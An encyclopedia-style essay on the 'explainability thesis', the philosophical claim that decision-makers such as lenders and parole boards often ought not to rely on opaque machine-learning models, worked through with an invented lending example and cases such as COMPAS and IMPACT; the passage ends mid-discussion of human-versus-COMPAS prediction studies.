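# The explainability thesis: when a decision-maker ought not to rely on an opaque model

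## What the explainability thesis says

The explainability thesis is the claim in moral philosophy that decision-makers often have an obligation not to rely on black box systems. A decision-maker is the person or institution that makes a decision and is responsible for it, whatever tools it uses, such as a bank that grants loans or a board that grants parole. The decision-subject is the person the decision is about. A model is a black box, or opaque, when the people who rely on it cannot know the basis for a given output. Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data instead of following rules someone wrote, tends to produce opaque models. Banks and courts now use some of these models in decisions that can change a person's life.

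The name and the fullest defence of the thesis come from Grant, Behrends and Basl, in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, which *Philosophical Studies* published online in August 2023 and in print in 2025. The argument is older than the name. Grant (2023) lists a first presentation at an ethics congress in Colorado in August 2020. Five months later, Basl, Behrends and Grant (2021) set out the complaint behind it in the talk *What We Owe to Decision Subjects*. They thought moral concern about black boxes had centred on what transparency is, whether automated systems can have it, and what to do if they cannot. They wanted to ask first what we owe to decision-subjects in general, and only then about transparency. Their abstract for the talk outlines this argument but does not use the phrase "explainability thesis", which appears in a section heading of the article.

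What we owe, on their account, is consideration. A duty of consideration is a duty owed to a decision-subject to take the right things into account in the right way when deciding. Grant and colleagues count both epistemic and practical duties under this head. The epistemic ones, which they also call evidential, concern what the decision-maker believes and on what evidence. The practical ones concern which reasons count in choosing what to do, and how much they weigh. Some practical duties are agential: they require that someone capable of moral judgment do the reasoning. (Other writers object to opacity on other grounds, such as the decision-subject's autonomy.)

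As reconstructed here, the argument from these duties to the thesis is short. A bank that cannot know the grounds for a model's output cannot make sure that it may act on them. Sometimes the grounds will be bad, and then the bank has failed the applicant even if nobody finds out.

### A lender with 1,000 applicants

An invented case makes the parts of the thesis easier to keep apart. A lender has 1,000 applicants and a model that estimates each one's chance of default from a large number of inputs. A loan that the borrower repays earns the lender 100, and a default costs it 900. If *p* is the chance of default, the lender can expect to make

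100 × (1 − *p*) − 900 × *p* = 100 − 1,000 × *p*

on the loan. That is more than zero only when *p* is below 0.10, so the lender approves everyone with an estimate below 10% and refuses the rest. An applicant at 7% is worth 30 to the lender on average. An applicant at 14% would lose it 40.

People tend to confuse the prediction, the decision rule and the decision. The prediction is the model's estimate, say 14%. The decision rule, here "approve below 10%", fixes what the lender will do given the facts about a case, and includes any cut-off applied to a score. The decision is the refusal. Leonard (2018), in *Computer Says No*, insists that so-called automated decision systems make predictions, which human beings then use to decide. That was a fair description of many systems, but a lender can also program the cut-off into the software and send refusals that nobody reviews. Even then, the lender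 made the decision when it adopted the rule.

If the lender finds a way to recover more from defaulters, so that a default costs 400 instead of 900, the cut-off moves to 20%. An applicant at 14% now gets the loan, although the prediction hasn't changed. A complaint about a refusal can therefore be about the estimate or about the cut-off, and opacity may affect one without the other. This lender knows its cut-off, even though its estimates are opaque. If it had instead trained a model on its loan officers' past choices, so that the output was just "approve" or "refuse", there would be no visible cut-off either, and the lender would not know its own decision rule.

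One refused applicant asks what the lender considered. The lender can send her the list of inputs, her estimate of 14% and the 10% cut-off, but it cannot tell her how the inputs produced the 14%. She might reasonably want to know whether her postcode counted against her, because a postcode can be a proxy, a feature that stands in for a missing or forbidden one, such as race. The lender can truthfully reply that race is not an input and still not know whether her postcode stood in for it.

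### The four qualifications

The thesis is carefully worded, and each part can be misread. The interpretations below are partly reconstructed, and Grant and colleagues are responsible only for the views credited to them.

The word *often* in the thesis allows for exceptions. For Basl, Behrends and Grant, how much transparency a decision-maker needs, and what kind, depends on the moral considerations in the context. Their standard cases are high-stakes decisions, such as those about loans and parole. A shop that uses an opaque model to choose which of two coupons to send a customer probably owes that customer very little consideration, so the thesis has little force there.

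*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that, other things being equal, decision-makers should use a deterministic system or direct human action instead of an opaque system, unless the opaque one clearly improves outcomes, streamlines the process or saves inputs. This default is broader than the explainability thesis, since it also covers the coupons, but it is easier to defeat. Saving a few hours of staff time would be enough to justify a lender's use of an opaque system under this default, but would not normally override a duty to the applicant.

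Grant and colleagues write that violations of the duties of consideration generate "a weighty consideration against the use of opaque decision systems". This wording describes a pro tanto duty, which has real weight but which stronger reasons can outweigh. A promise to meet a friend, for example, gives way to a medical emergency but not to a mild preference for staying at home. The thesis therefore has two readings. On the weaker one, decision-makers often have a duty that counts against using an opaque model. On the stronger one, they often ought not to use it, all things considered. The stronger reading also requires that the benefits of opaque models are often too small to outweigh the duty, and the duties of consideration alone don't establish this. It seems safer to start from the weaker reading and treat the stronger one as still needing an argument.

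The thesis is about relying on an opaque model, which means letting it settle, or help to settle, what happens to someone. It doesn't forbid building such a model, studying it or keeping it in a laboratory. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, borrows a division of roles from earlier work on loan-risk systems. The operator is the bank teller who enters the applicant's data and receives the output. The executor is the back-office employee who uses that output to decide whether to accept the application. The teller only operates the system, while the executor and the bank the executor acts for rely on it.

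A lender can also rely on a model to different degrees. It might refuse everyone above the cut-off automatically, give the estimate to a loan officer along with the file, or use the model only to pick out refusals that deserve a second look. Even in the second case, an officer who sees a missed payment in the file may not know whether to mark the applicant down for it, because the 14% may already reflect it. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* argues for explainability from the needs of decision-makers like this officer, whereas earlier defences focused on the people who receive the decision and on the decision itself.

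*Black box.* *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) points out that an opaque system can be reliable even though it gives its users and the people it affects no insight into how it reached its results. Zednik adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition that a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik reads these as the steps or states that the person could cite to explain the output. So the same model can be opaque to the applicant and clear to the engineer who built it. Humphreys also has a stricter notion for cases where the person could not come to know the relevant elements, given limits of time, money and computing power.

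The thesis needs something close to the stricter notion of opacity, applied to the decision-maker. A lender that could understand its model with an afternoon's reading but hasn't bothered is careless, and should do the reading. But if no amount of effort would let the lender understand the model, it has to ask whether to use it at all.

### Where opacity comes from

Opacity has three common sources, and disclosure works very differently on each.

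Secrecy is the simplest form of opacity. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* notes that institutions sometimes fail to tell people that they use an AI system, or how it works. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) calls this operational opacity and attributes it to the systems being proprietary. Disclosure removes it completely, but owners have reasons to refuse, because applicants who know the formula may game it and competitors may copy it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that these reasons can also serve as cover for decision-makers who put their private benefit ahead of the public's.

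Whether a secret model counts as a black box under the thesis depends on whom it is hidden from. If a lender understands its model but hides it from applicants, the model is not a black box, and the applicants' complaint is about candour. If a software vendor hides the model from the lender, the lender is relying on something whose grounds it cannot know, even if the formula is only four lines long. The lender can fix this with a contract that requires the vendor to disclose the model.

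Opacity from lack of expertise is different because the information may already be public. If the lender published its code, most applicants still would not understand it. Chesterman observes in *AI's "Black Box" Problem* that reliance on these systems is growing even as non-specialists become less able to understand them. Disclosure removes this sort of opacity only if someone who understands the material explains it in ordinary words. A small lender may understand the model no better than its applicants do, but it can hire a statistician.

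Opacity is hardest to address when it comes from the model's complexity. As Zednik explains, the developers of a machine-learning system choose its general architecture and learning procedure, but the training process normally sets its parameters, the internal numbers that turn inputs into outputs. The developers can usually look these numbers up, but the numbers interact, often in nonlinear ways, so nobody can follow a particular applicant's data through to a particular estimate. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes such a system as typically "opaque even to the expert". A lender could therefore publish every parameter and its applicant would still not know what had counted against her.

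*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* finds that meaningful disclosure is possible even for technically inscrutable algorithms, and proposes tying disclosure requirements to the quality of decisions. Strong disparities between social groups, or errors that fall mostly on one side, would then create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the decision-maker could rebut. The lender could report how many of its approved borrowers defaulted and how its refusals were distributed across groups. A regulator would learn a lot from these figures, but the lender could not use them to answer the applicant's letter.

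### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

Developers can deal with opacity that comes from complexity in two ways. They can build an interpretable model, which a person can follow from inputs to output, or they can build an opaque model and use a second method to produce a post hoc explanation of its output. The results may look identical to an applicant.

Suppose the lender's model were a short list of rules. It starts at 4%, adds 6 points for a missed payment in the past year, adds 4 points if debts exceed 40% of income, and subtracts 2 points for five years in the same job. The applicant has missed a payment, has debts above the 40% threshold and started her job last spring, so she comes out at 14%. She can check the sum herself and see that without the missed payment she would be at 8% and get the loan. The list may be crude or unfair, but anyone who reads it can find its faults.

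The opaque model also gives her 14%. A second program makes many small changes to her data, records how the estimate moves each time, and fits a simple formula to the results. According to the formula, the missed payment added 6 points and the debts added 4. She waits a year for the missed payment to drop off her record, then applies again with everything else unchanged, expecting 8%. The model returns 11%, and the lender refuses her again. The explanation only approximated the model, and it was wrong about her second application because the formula left out some pattern in her account activity that also affected the estimate.

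How often real methods fail like this is an empirical question, but the worry is serious. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that the prevailing approaches to explainable AI often can't reveal the actual reasons for an automated decision, and often can't guide action and planning, which is what the applicant wanted her explanation for. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) treats post hoc methods as one attempt to "open up" the black box. Zednik is more hopeful. He holds that different people need different things explained and that various analytic techniques can answer some of their questions, though some systems may stay opaque even after the best techniques are applied.

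Under the thesis, whether a post hoc method removes the obligation depends on whether its explanations are faithful to the model. If the method gave the lender the actual grounds for each estimate, the model would no longer be a black box to the lender, and the obligation would not apply. An explanation that is merely plausible leaves the obligation in place, and may make matters worse by persuading the lender that it understands the model.

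### Three claims that people confuse with the thesis

The explainability thesis is closely related to the right to explanation, which is a decision-subject's claim to be told how or why a decision was reached. The thesis concerns how the decision-maker decides, and it can apply even when nobody asks for an explanation. A lender could weigh every application properly using an interpretable model but ignore applicants who ask for reasons, which might infringe a right to explanation but would not breach a duty of consideration. Another lender could breach that duty by refusing someone for a reason it should not have used, and still explain the refusal fully and honestly.

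Objections to a right to explanation therefore do not automatically apply to the thesis. According to a summary by the research group MINT, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that a general right of this kind is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. One could accept all of that and keep the thesis. Taylor raises a stronger challenge in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), arguing that satisfying the moral motives for wanting explanations requires something difficult or even impossible to extract from automated systems, and that we would do better to evaluate those systems by their outcomes. A defender of the thesis already accepts the first claim about black boxes, but the second is harder to answer. If good outcomes were all that applicants could ask for, a lender with a good record would owe them nothing further, so defenders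 of the thesis have to show that such a lender still owes applicants something more.

The thesis covers only some decisions about people, so a second confusion is to read it as a demand that all AI be explainable. When a bank uses an opaque model to predict which of its cash machines will break down next, it has no decision-subject to wrong. The thesis also does not require a model to "explain its reasoning", which *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* says would take far more moral autonomy than we currently attribute to AI systems.

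Blanket demands are also vague, a problem that one of the three philosophers had already taken up with other co-authors. In *Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics*, Basl, Sandler and Tiell (2021) argue that a general commitment to transparency or explainability is little more than a platitude until someone works out what it requires in a particular setting. They take informed consent in medicine as their model. It began as a way of respecting patients' autonomy, but it guided doctors only once people had broken it down into conditions (disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness) and settled what each requires in practice. Those requirements differ between an emergency room and an ordinary clinic. Because the thesis includes the word "often", the same kind of work remains to be done for lending, parole and other settings.

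Finally, the explainability thesis is separate from the idea that machines must never decide. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, quotes a warning from nearly fifty years earlier that "a computer must never make a management decision", and gives an example that helps show the difference. A lender could collect an applicant's details, fetch a credit report and decide on the credit score alone, and the procedure would be essentially the same whether a clerk or a computer carried it out. If the lender can follow how the score arises, full automation involves no black box. An officer who signs whatever an opaque model recommends, however, relies on a black box even though a human makes the decision. Agential duties bring the thesis closer to the old warning, because they require moral judgment from whoever does the reasoning,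 but they need a separate argument.

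## Identifying the duty that opacity may breach

Critics of opaque models tend to agree that a lender should not refuse people loans based on a model it can't understand, but they disagree about why. The wrong may be that the lender has judged the applicant badly, or that it has left her no way to contest the decision. Some philosophers think the main wrong is to the public, which cannot check how a powerful institution uses its power. A lender could correct one of these wrongs without correcting the others, so an assessment has to begin by asking who owes what to whom.

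### The trouble with starting from transparency

The obvious defence of the explainability thesis is that decision-makers ought to be transparent and nobody can be transparent about a black box, so decision-makers ought not to rely on one. Grant, Behrends and Basl call this the transparency defence and offer their own account in its place.

The first premise is the weak point. Many scholars object to opaque systems in high-stakes decisions, but Grant and colleagues point out that there is no widely accepted explanation of why transparent systems are morally better. Transparency is not good in every setting. A school should not publish its exam papers a week early, for example, even though doing so would make it more transparent. If lenders ought to be open where examiners ought not, something other than transparency explains the difference, and a defence of the thesis should identify it.

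The duty is harder to identify because transparency has no agreed definition. In lending alone, the word has at least two common uses. Consumer Reports' *Transparency, Explainability, and Interpretability in AI/ML Credit Underwriting Models* distinguishes telling consumers that a lender uses an algorithm from seeing how a model reaches a decision. A lender can do the first in a line of small print without doing the second.

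Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, borrows a finer division of transparency from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. Functional transparency is knowledge of the high-level rules that connect inputs to outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the particular code generates results. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program produced a particular output on one occasion from the data it had. Suppose a corrupted file turned an applicant's income of 42,000 into 4,200. An engineer could know that low incomes raise the estimate, and understand the code thoroughly, but still miss the mistake because only that run would show it.

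The lender therefore can't tell what a duty to be transparent requires until someone specifies the kind and amount of transparency. Grant and colleagues could reply that we should first identify the duty, then work out what transparency it requires. If the lender has a duty to get an applicant's income right, somebody must be able to inspect her record and the model run that used it. If it has a duty not to count her race against her, somebody must know which inputs and combinations of inputs change the estimate. A duty to use a reasonably accurate method might require only good test results.

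This reply doesn't end the disagreement, since people who disagreed about transparency may also disagree about duties. But people already know how to argue about such duties. A parole board member can have a sensible view on whether a prisoner's childhood address should count against him without a theory of transparency.

### Duties of consideration

A duty of consideration governs how a decision is made. If a teacher gives an essay a B without reading it, the mark may happen to be correct, and he may even invent a convincing explanation for it. The student still has a complaint, because he did not consider her work.

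The argument from these duties to the explainability thesis assumes that when a decision-maker adopts a model's output, the grounds of that output become part of the grounds of the decision. A lender that adopts an opaque model's output therefore also adopts any bad grounds behind it, and sometimes breaches its duty by relying on them.

That "sometimes" matches the claim by Grant and colleagues that the use of automated systems sometimes violates these duties, but the explainability thesis contains the word "often". One could close the gap by showing that bad grounds are common in practice, or by arguing that due consideration includes taking care. If it does, a lender whose opaque model happens to have impeccable grounds has still failed its applicants, much as a driver who shuts his eyes at a junction has done wrong even if no car was coming. The second argument gives a stronger result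 but requires a more demanding duty, and a critic could fairly say that a lender that tested its model at length has taken care.

Grant and colleagues divide the evidential duties into those concerning accuracy, the neglect of available evidence, and the use of morally inadmissible evidence. A lender might breach the first kind by trusting a badly calibrated estimate, the second by not reading a letter in which an applicant shows that her missed payment was her bank's mistake, and the third by buying her medical history from a data broker. The practical duties remain even when the evidence is perfect. If an applicant really has a 14% chance of default, the lender must still decide what to do. Its 10% cut-off reflects only its own profits and losses. Better data would not settle whether it may ignore the harm of a refusal to the applicant, because that is a question about reasons for action.

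One real case shows both sorts of failure. *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them* (Rubel, Castro and Pham 2021) describes how Carmen Arroyo tried to move her son Mikhail into her apartment after an accident had left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. The apartment manager ran a check with a screening product called CrimSAFE. The report indicated that Mikhail had a disqualifying criminal record but gave no date, offence or outcome, and the manager turned him down. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime. The manager could not judge the evidence without knowing what it was, and nobody asked whether an old charge mattered for a man who could not walk. CrimSAFE was opaque to the manager because its vendor withheld the details, so a very simple program could have done the same harm.

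### What the decision-subject needs to be able to do

Vredenburgh's argument starts instead with the person affected by the decision. The opening case is IMPACT, a complex, proprietary model that Mathematica Policy Research developed and the public schools of Washington, D.C. used to identify poorly performing teachers. Rubel and colleagues, who discuss the same case, report that the district fired teachers with scores in about the bottom 2% in 2010 and the bottom 5% in 2011. The teachers could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how the district could justify judging people by "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation". Vredenburgh compares their position to that of Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who goes to his execution without learning the charge.

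What these people lack, for Vredenburgh, is informed self-advocacy. This is a group of abilities: to have a say in the rules, to adjust one's behaviour to them, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. The argument then runs:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy wherever they are subject to hierarchical institutions that they cannot reasonably avoid.
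2. Opacity threatens that interest, whether it comes from an algorithm or an ordinary bureaucracy.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives, at a cost that everyone can tolerate.
4. Constraints on decision-makers that meet these conditions are rights, so people in such institutions have a right to explanation.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. One objection to it is that audits, or isolated pieces of evidence, would protect people just as well. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw a possible case of discrimination and filed a complaint. Without a father who knew the law, Behm would probably have done nothing,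 because people who aren't experts can seldom tell from a bare fact that an employer has used an objectionable criterion. They need to know why the employer thought the criterion was relevant. The example seems right, but it supports giving people a lawyer at least as strongly as giving them an explanation. Vredenburgh partly accepts this, and says that decision-makers must also provide free experts and advocates.

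Vredenburgh also limits the right because a full account of a complex model would be useless to most people, and a personalised one might be prohibitively expensive. The right therefore covers only high-level descriptions of the relevant rules, together with either the reasons for those rules or general facts about what causes the outcomes the institution cares about. A loan applicant would learn roughly how the lender ranks people and what tends to make borrowers repay. The lender could keep using its complicated model to make the decisions and use simpler rules to explain them.

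Vredenburgh's right to explanation gives the explainability thesis limited support. It excludes opaque procedures only where the stakes are high, the institution is distributing harms or entitlements, and people have no opportunity to learn how to conform to the rules. Elsewhere, a lender may use an opaque model if it explains its decisions well enough. The right also depends on the market. Vredenburgh suggests that if a government made banks use several different credit-scoring models, applicants would have less need for a personalised explanation of any one of them. A duty of consideration doesn't weaken in this way, because a lender that marks an applicant down for her postcode isn't excused by the fact that other lenders might not have.

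### What the public needs to be able to check

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that these systems matter mainly because some people use them to govern others. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. Governing means using power to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution functions. Governing power is permissible only if it is legitimate and the right people hold it. Lazar also requires publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to work out that these conditions hold. They can do so only if the powerful can explain their decisions, so the powerful owe explanations to the political community as a whole.

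Lazar's example of concentrated power is COMPAS, software that informs decisions about pre-trial detention in the United States. Previously, no individual could influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions at once without going through legislatures or courts. The chief executive of Northpointe, the company that owns COMPAS, could do so by telling the engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness. Even if each defendant got a decent hearing from a careful judge, the public would still have reason to ask what the company had changed and why.

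It is less clear that a lender with 1,000 applicants governs anyone. It has power over them, but it would be odd to say that it owes the whole country an account of its loan book. A scoring company whose model most lenders use more plausibly governs people, and Lazar argues that modest effects on each person can add up to a great deal of power. The publicity requirement is therefore strongest for large systems, whereas even a landlord with one flat to let can breach a duty of consideration. Lazar doesn't claim that publicity is the only reason explanations matter, and regards Vredenburgh's argument as complementary.

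Binns also works from political philosophy, but on his account the complaint again belongs to the decision-subject. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), one party is accountable to another if it must justify its conduct to them and may face a sanction if they find the justification inadequate. Public reason is the idea that people with power should justify their use of it in terms that others can accept despite having different values. A lender would therefore have to defend its model's design to an applicant in terms she could accept, rather than just tell her that the model works, and risk some penalty if the defence failed.

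### What people could reasonably endorse

Rubel and colleagues ask whether the district wronged the teachers it fired under IMPACT. They argue that the harm of losing a job does not settle the question, because firing someone can be justified. Relying on scores that were poor evidence need not be unfair either, since the errors may have fallen evenly on all teachers. Drawing on Kant, Rawls and Scanlon, they hold that an action is permissible only if it is allowed by principles that everyone subject to the action could reasonably endorse.

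Much of a teacher's IMPACT score came from a value-added model, a statistical method that tries to isolate one teacher's contribution from pupils' yearly test results. Pupils' poverty also affects those results, and the share of pupils from low-income families ranged from nearly a quarter in the city's wealthiest ward to 88% in its poorest. Rubel and colleagues cite the American Statistical Association's warning that teachers account for about 1% to 14% of the variability in test scores in studies of these models. A teacher could hardly endorse a principle that let her employer fire her over such a score.

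This argument doesn't depend on opacity. The teachers would have had the same complaint if the district had published every line of the model, and an opaque model that measured teaching well might have passed the test. Rubel and colleagues address opacity through a separate claim to information, which they also base on autonomy. Information is partly of practical use, because people can use it to correct a mistake or soften its effects. But they think people also have a claim to understand what has happened to them in the important parts of their lives, even when they can do nothing about it. On this view, Carmen Arroyo was entitled to know what had kept her son out, whether or not the manager would have changed the decision.

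### Autonomy, trust and explicability

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen argues that opaque algorithms undermine people's autonomy when they hide the causes of life-changing outcomes, such as a bail decision or a medical diagnosis. Vaassen understands transparency and opacity causally, and draws on recent work about why causal explanations are valuable. People shape their lives by learning what causes what and acting on it, so they are less able to steer towards the life they want when they don't know what caused such an outcome. Unlike Vredenburgh's argument, this one doesn't need an institution that people cannot avoid, although it does need high stakes. It has difficulty with causes that nobody can change. If an applicant learns that a lender refused her because of something she did at nineteen, she has a causal explanation but is no better able to get the loan.

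Business ethics offers an argument that grounds the duty to explain in trust. When an applicant hands over her bank records, neither she nor the lender can foresee every use the lender will make of them or every mistake that may follow. Her consent makes sense only if she can count on the lender to answer for its actions later. A lender that asks for this trust therefore takes on a duty to explain what it did, at least once something has gone wrong. The argument fits commercial relationships well but applies poorly to a prisoner before a parole board, since nobody asked him to trust the board.

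Microsoft, Google and the World Economic Forum have all endorsed some version of a principle of explicability, meaning that people should be able to get a clear account of how an AI system makes its decisions. A philosopher could treat this as a prima facie duty, W. D. Ross's older name for a pro tanto duty, without seeking a deeper ground for it. Those who deploy a system powerful enough to affect people's lives would then have a duty to make it explicable. Such a duty is simple and leaves room for exceptions. But it still faces the definition problem, because the principle alone does not determine what counts as a clear account, or why a lender should owe one for a loan and not for a coupon.

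### The case against a general right to explanation

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider three versions: a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, a right that rests on public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They argue that each version is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what its supporters want. They add that supporters demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in science policy, without good reason. They allow exceptions, such as when only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision about an individual, but think these are too rare and scattered to support a right.

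If all of this is correct, the objection that explanations are superfluous doesn't defeat a duty of consideration, because that duty doesn't require explanations. The objection that explanations are impossible may even help the case for the thesis. If nobody can extract the grounds of an estimate from a black box, an applicant can't have a right to hear them from a lender that uses one, but the lender could have used something else. The objection that the thesis singles out automated decisions is also much weaker, at least in principle, because loan officers and parole boards owe consideration as much as users of software do.

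The claim that other means would work better is a more serious threat to the thesis. If a lender can use audits and appeals to ensure that its estimates are accurate and that race plays no part in them, it may meet many of its evidential duties without understanding the model. Defenders of the thesis can then either argue that such checks miss too much, which is a question of fact, or appeal instead to practical duties that no audit of outcomes could discharge. Taylor's proposal to judge automated systems by their outcomes poses a similar problem for the thesis.

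Cordasco and Véliz (2026) challenge Vredenburgh's ground in particular. An explanation helps people to stand up for themselves only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (others can check it). Cordasco and Véliz argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended settings, where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria rather than set them in advance. Hiring a head of research is probably open-ended in this sense, unlike setting the minimum age for a driving licence.

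An interviewer for such a post may form a sound judgment from dozens of small impressions that nobody could check if she reported them. People could check a report of the candidate's degrees and years of experience, but those aren't why she decided. If she decided on degrees and experience alone, her explanation would be both true and checkable, but she would choose worse people. Cordasco and Véliz find a similar trade-off in AI systems. Since a general demand for explanations that are both true and checkable would make decisions systematically worse, they conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to them. Where people do have a claim to such an explanation, it rests on legality, fairness or trust.

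This argument bears more directly on duties of consideration than Karlan and Kugelberg's does. The interviewer has considered the candidate even though she can't list her reasons, so she hasn't breached the duty. But a lender that insists on understanding its model may have to accept less accuracy, and accuracy is itself one of the evidential duties. The conflict that Cordasco and Véliz describe between explanation and good decisions can therefore arise within the duty of consideration, between two things the lender owes an applicant. This doesn't refute the duty, but the duty alone doesn't establish that the lender must give up the model.

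### A lender that understands its rule and keeps it secret

Suppose the lender replaces its opaque model with the short list of rules, which adds points for a missed payment and for heavy debts and subtracts them for five years in the same job. The lender's staff understand the list completely, but the lender treats it as a trade secret. The table shows what each ground implies about this lender. The entries are inferences from the arguments, since none of these philosophers discusses the example.

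| Ground | Who can complain of a breach | Can an applicant waive the duty? | Does the secret rule satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due consideration (Grant and colleagues) | Any applicant, even one who got the loan | Perhaps, if she knows what she is giving up | Yes, if the rule and the evidence are acceptable |
| Informed self-advocacy (Vredenburgh) | People who cannot reasonably avoid the lender | She can ignore the explanation, but the lender must still make one available | No |
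| Publicity (Lazar) | Any member of the political community | No, because the duty is not owed to her alone | No, if the lender governs |
| Reasonable endorsement (Rubel and colleagues) | Anyone subject to the rule | Not by consent alone, because the test is about principles | Possibly, but her claim to information remains |
| Autonomy (Vaassen) | People whose lives the decision changes | Probably, if her choice is free and informed | No |
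| Trust | Customers who handed over their data | In part, since the duty arises from her consent | Not once something has gone wrong |

Waivers deserve some suspicion. The lender might bring back its opaque model and offer a slightly lower interest rate to applicants who tick a box accepting its use. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* argues that consent to automated decisions often fails, because people lack the information they need or have no acceptable alternative. Here, the applicant can't know what she is agreeing to, because even the lender doesn't know what the model will count against her. If no other lender will deal with her, she also has no acceptable alternative. The paper also notes that relying on consent would leave poorer and more marginal people more exposed to illegitimate systems. An applicant with five other offers and a good grasp of the model's test results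 might give a valid waiver, but applicants like her need the loan least.

The secret list of points distinguishes the grounds more clearly. The applicant at 14% had debts just above the 40% threshold. If she had known, she might have paid off a credit card and been at 10%, just missing the cut-off. After five years in her job she would be at 8%. Even if the lender considered her properly, it has kept from her something that would help her plan. Vredenburgh and Vaassen can explain this complaint, which the duty of consideration does not cover. A defender of that duty can agree that the lender owes her something else as well.

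Partial disclosure is a possible compromise, but it gives whoever chooses what to disclose power over the person who receives the explanation. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines explanations that pick out a few features of a case and leave out the rest. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant about her missed payment, which she can only wait out, and leave out her debts, which she could reduce this month. For moderately important decisions, Babic and colleagues suggest something like an appeal system, in which people can apply for a justification instead of getting one automatically. That would spare the lender from writing 1,000 letters, but applicants would have to know that they could ask.

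The reverse arrangement is the harder test for the rival grounds. The lender keeps its opaque model, publishes simple rules that closely match the model's outputs, and pays for an independent adviser whom any applicant can consult. Applicants can now plan, and most of them can spot a mistake in their records, which may be all that informed self-advocacy requires. But if the model marks down one group of applicants for their postcodes in a way that the simple rules miss, the lender has decided their cases on a ground it would reject if it knew about it, and the adviser cannot tell the applicants that this has happened.

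## Checking the evidence behind the model's output

A lender that relies on a model also relies on the model's evidence, even if it does not know what that evidence is. Grant and colleagues distinguish three evidential duties, which concern accuracy, neglected evidence and morally inadmissible evidence. Each duty needs a separate check, because a lender can meet one and breach another.

### How accurate the estimates have to be

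A lender's duty of accuracy is plausibly a duty to use estimates that are accurate enough for what is at stake, and to check that they are. It can't be a duty to be right every time, because nobody knows in advance who will default. The lender can do much of the checking without knowing how the model works, by comparing the model's estimates for old applications with a record of who repaid.

The decision-maker also has to choose how to measure the model's accuracy. Classification accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that turn out right. Calibration is how closely the model's estimates match actual frequencies. If the model gives 100 applicants a 14% chance of default, about 14 of them should default. Ranking accuracy depends only on the order in which the model puts people. Statisticians often measure it by the AUC (area under the curve), which is roughly the chance that a randomly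 chosen defaulter has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who repaid. The AUC is about 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

Classification accuracy is the easiest of these measures to understand, but it misleads when the outcome is rare. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) used a set of Florida defendants, 11% of whom were rearrested for a violent crime. The COMPAS score was correct for 89% of the defendants. Predicting that none of them would be rearrested for a violent crime would have been just as accurate.

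Lenders also never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. If a lender refuses everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10%, it can confirm from its records that applicants at 7% default about 7% of the time, but it has no evidence about applicants at 14%. With a short list of rules, the lender could judge whether 6 points for a missed payment is plausible, given what other lenders have seen. With an opaque model, it would have to lend to some of the people it expects to lose money on and see whether they repay.

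Some tools don't give judges a number they can compare with what later happened. *The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools* (2017) objects that pretrial algorithms label people as at risk of violence without giving judges any sense of how likely violence is.

There is no agreed figure for "accurate enough", and public opinion may not supply one. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* reports a survey that asked people, for example, to imagine 100 offenders who would reoffend, then say how many COMPAS would wrongly classify as safe and how many such errors they would accept. People underestimated the errors in both credit scoring and predicting reoffending, and would accept even fewer than they guessed. So a lender can't assume that applicants who tolerate its model know how often it is wrong.

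### What the tests of COMPAS found

COMPAS is the best-known model that outsiders have tested without access to its inner workings. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants answer 137 questions after arrest, and the software returns scores from 1 to 10, which it labels low (1–4), medium (5–7) or high (8–10). By 2018, courts had used it to assess more than a million offenders.

Julia Dressel, then an undergraduate at Dartmouth College, noticed that people arguing about COMPAS assumed its predictions were better than human ones. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports that she looked for research proving this and found none. She and the computer scientist Hany Farid recruited 400 people online to make predictions about 1,000 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each volunteer read short descriptions of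 50 defendants, giving their sex, age and criminal history, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years.

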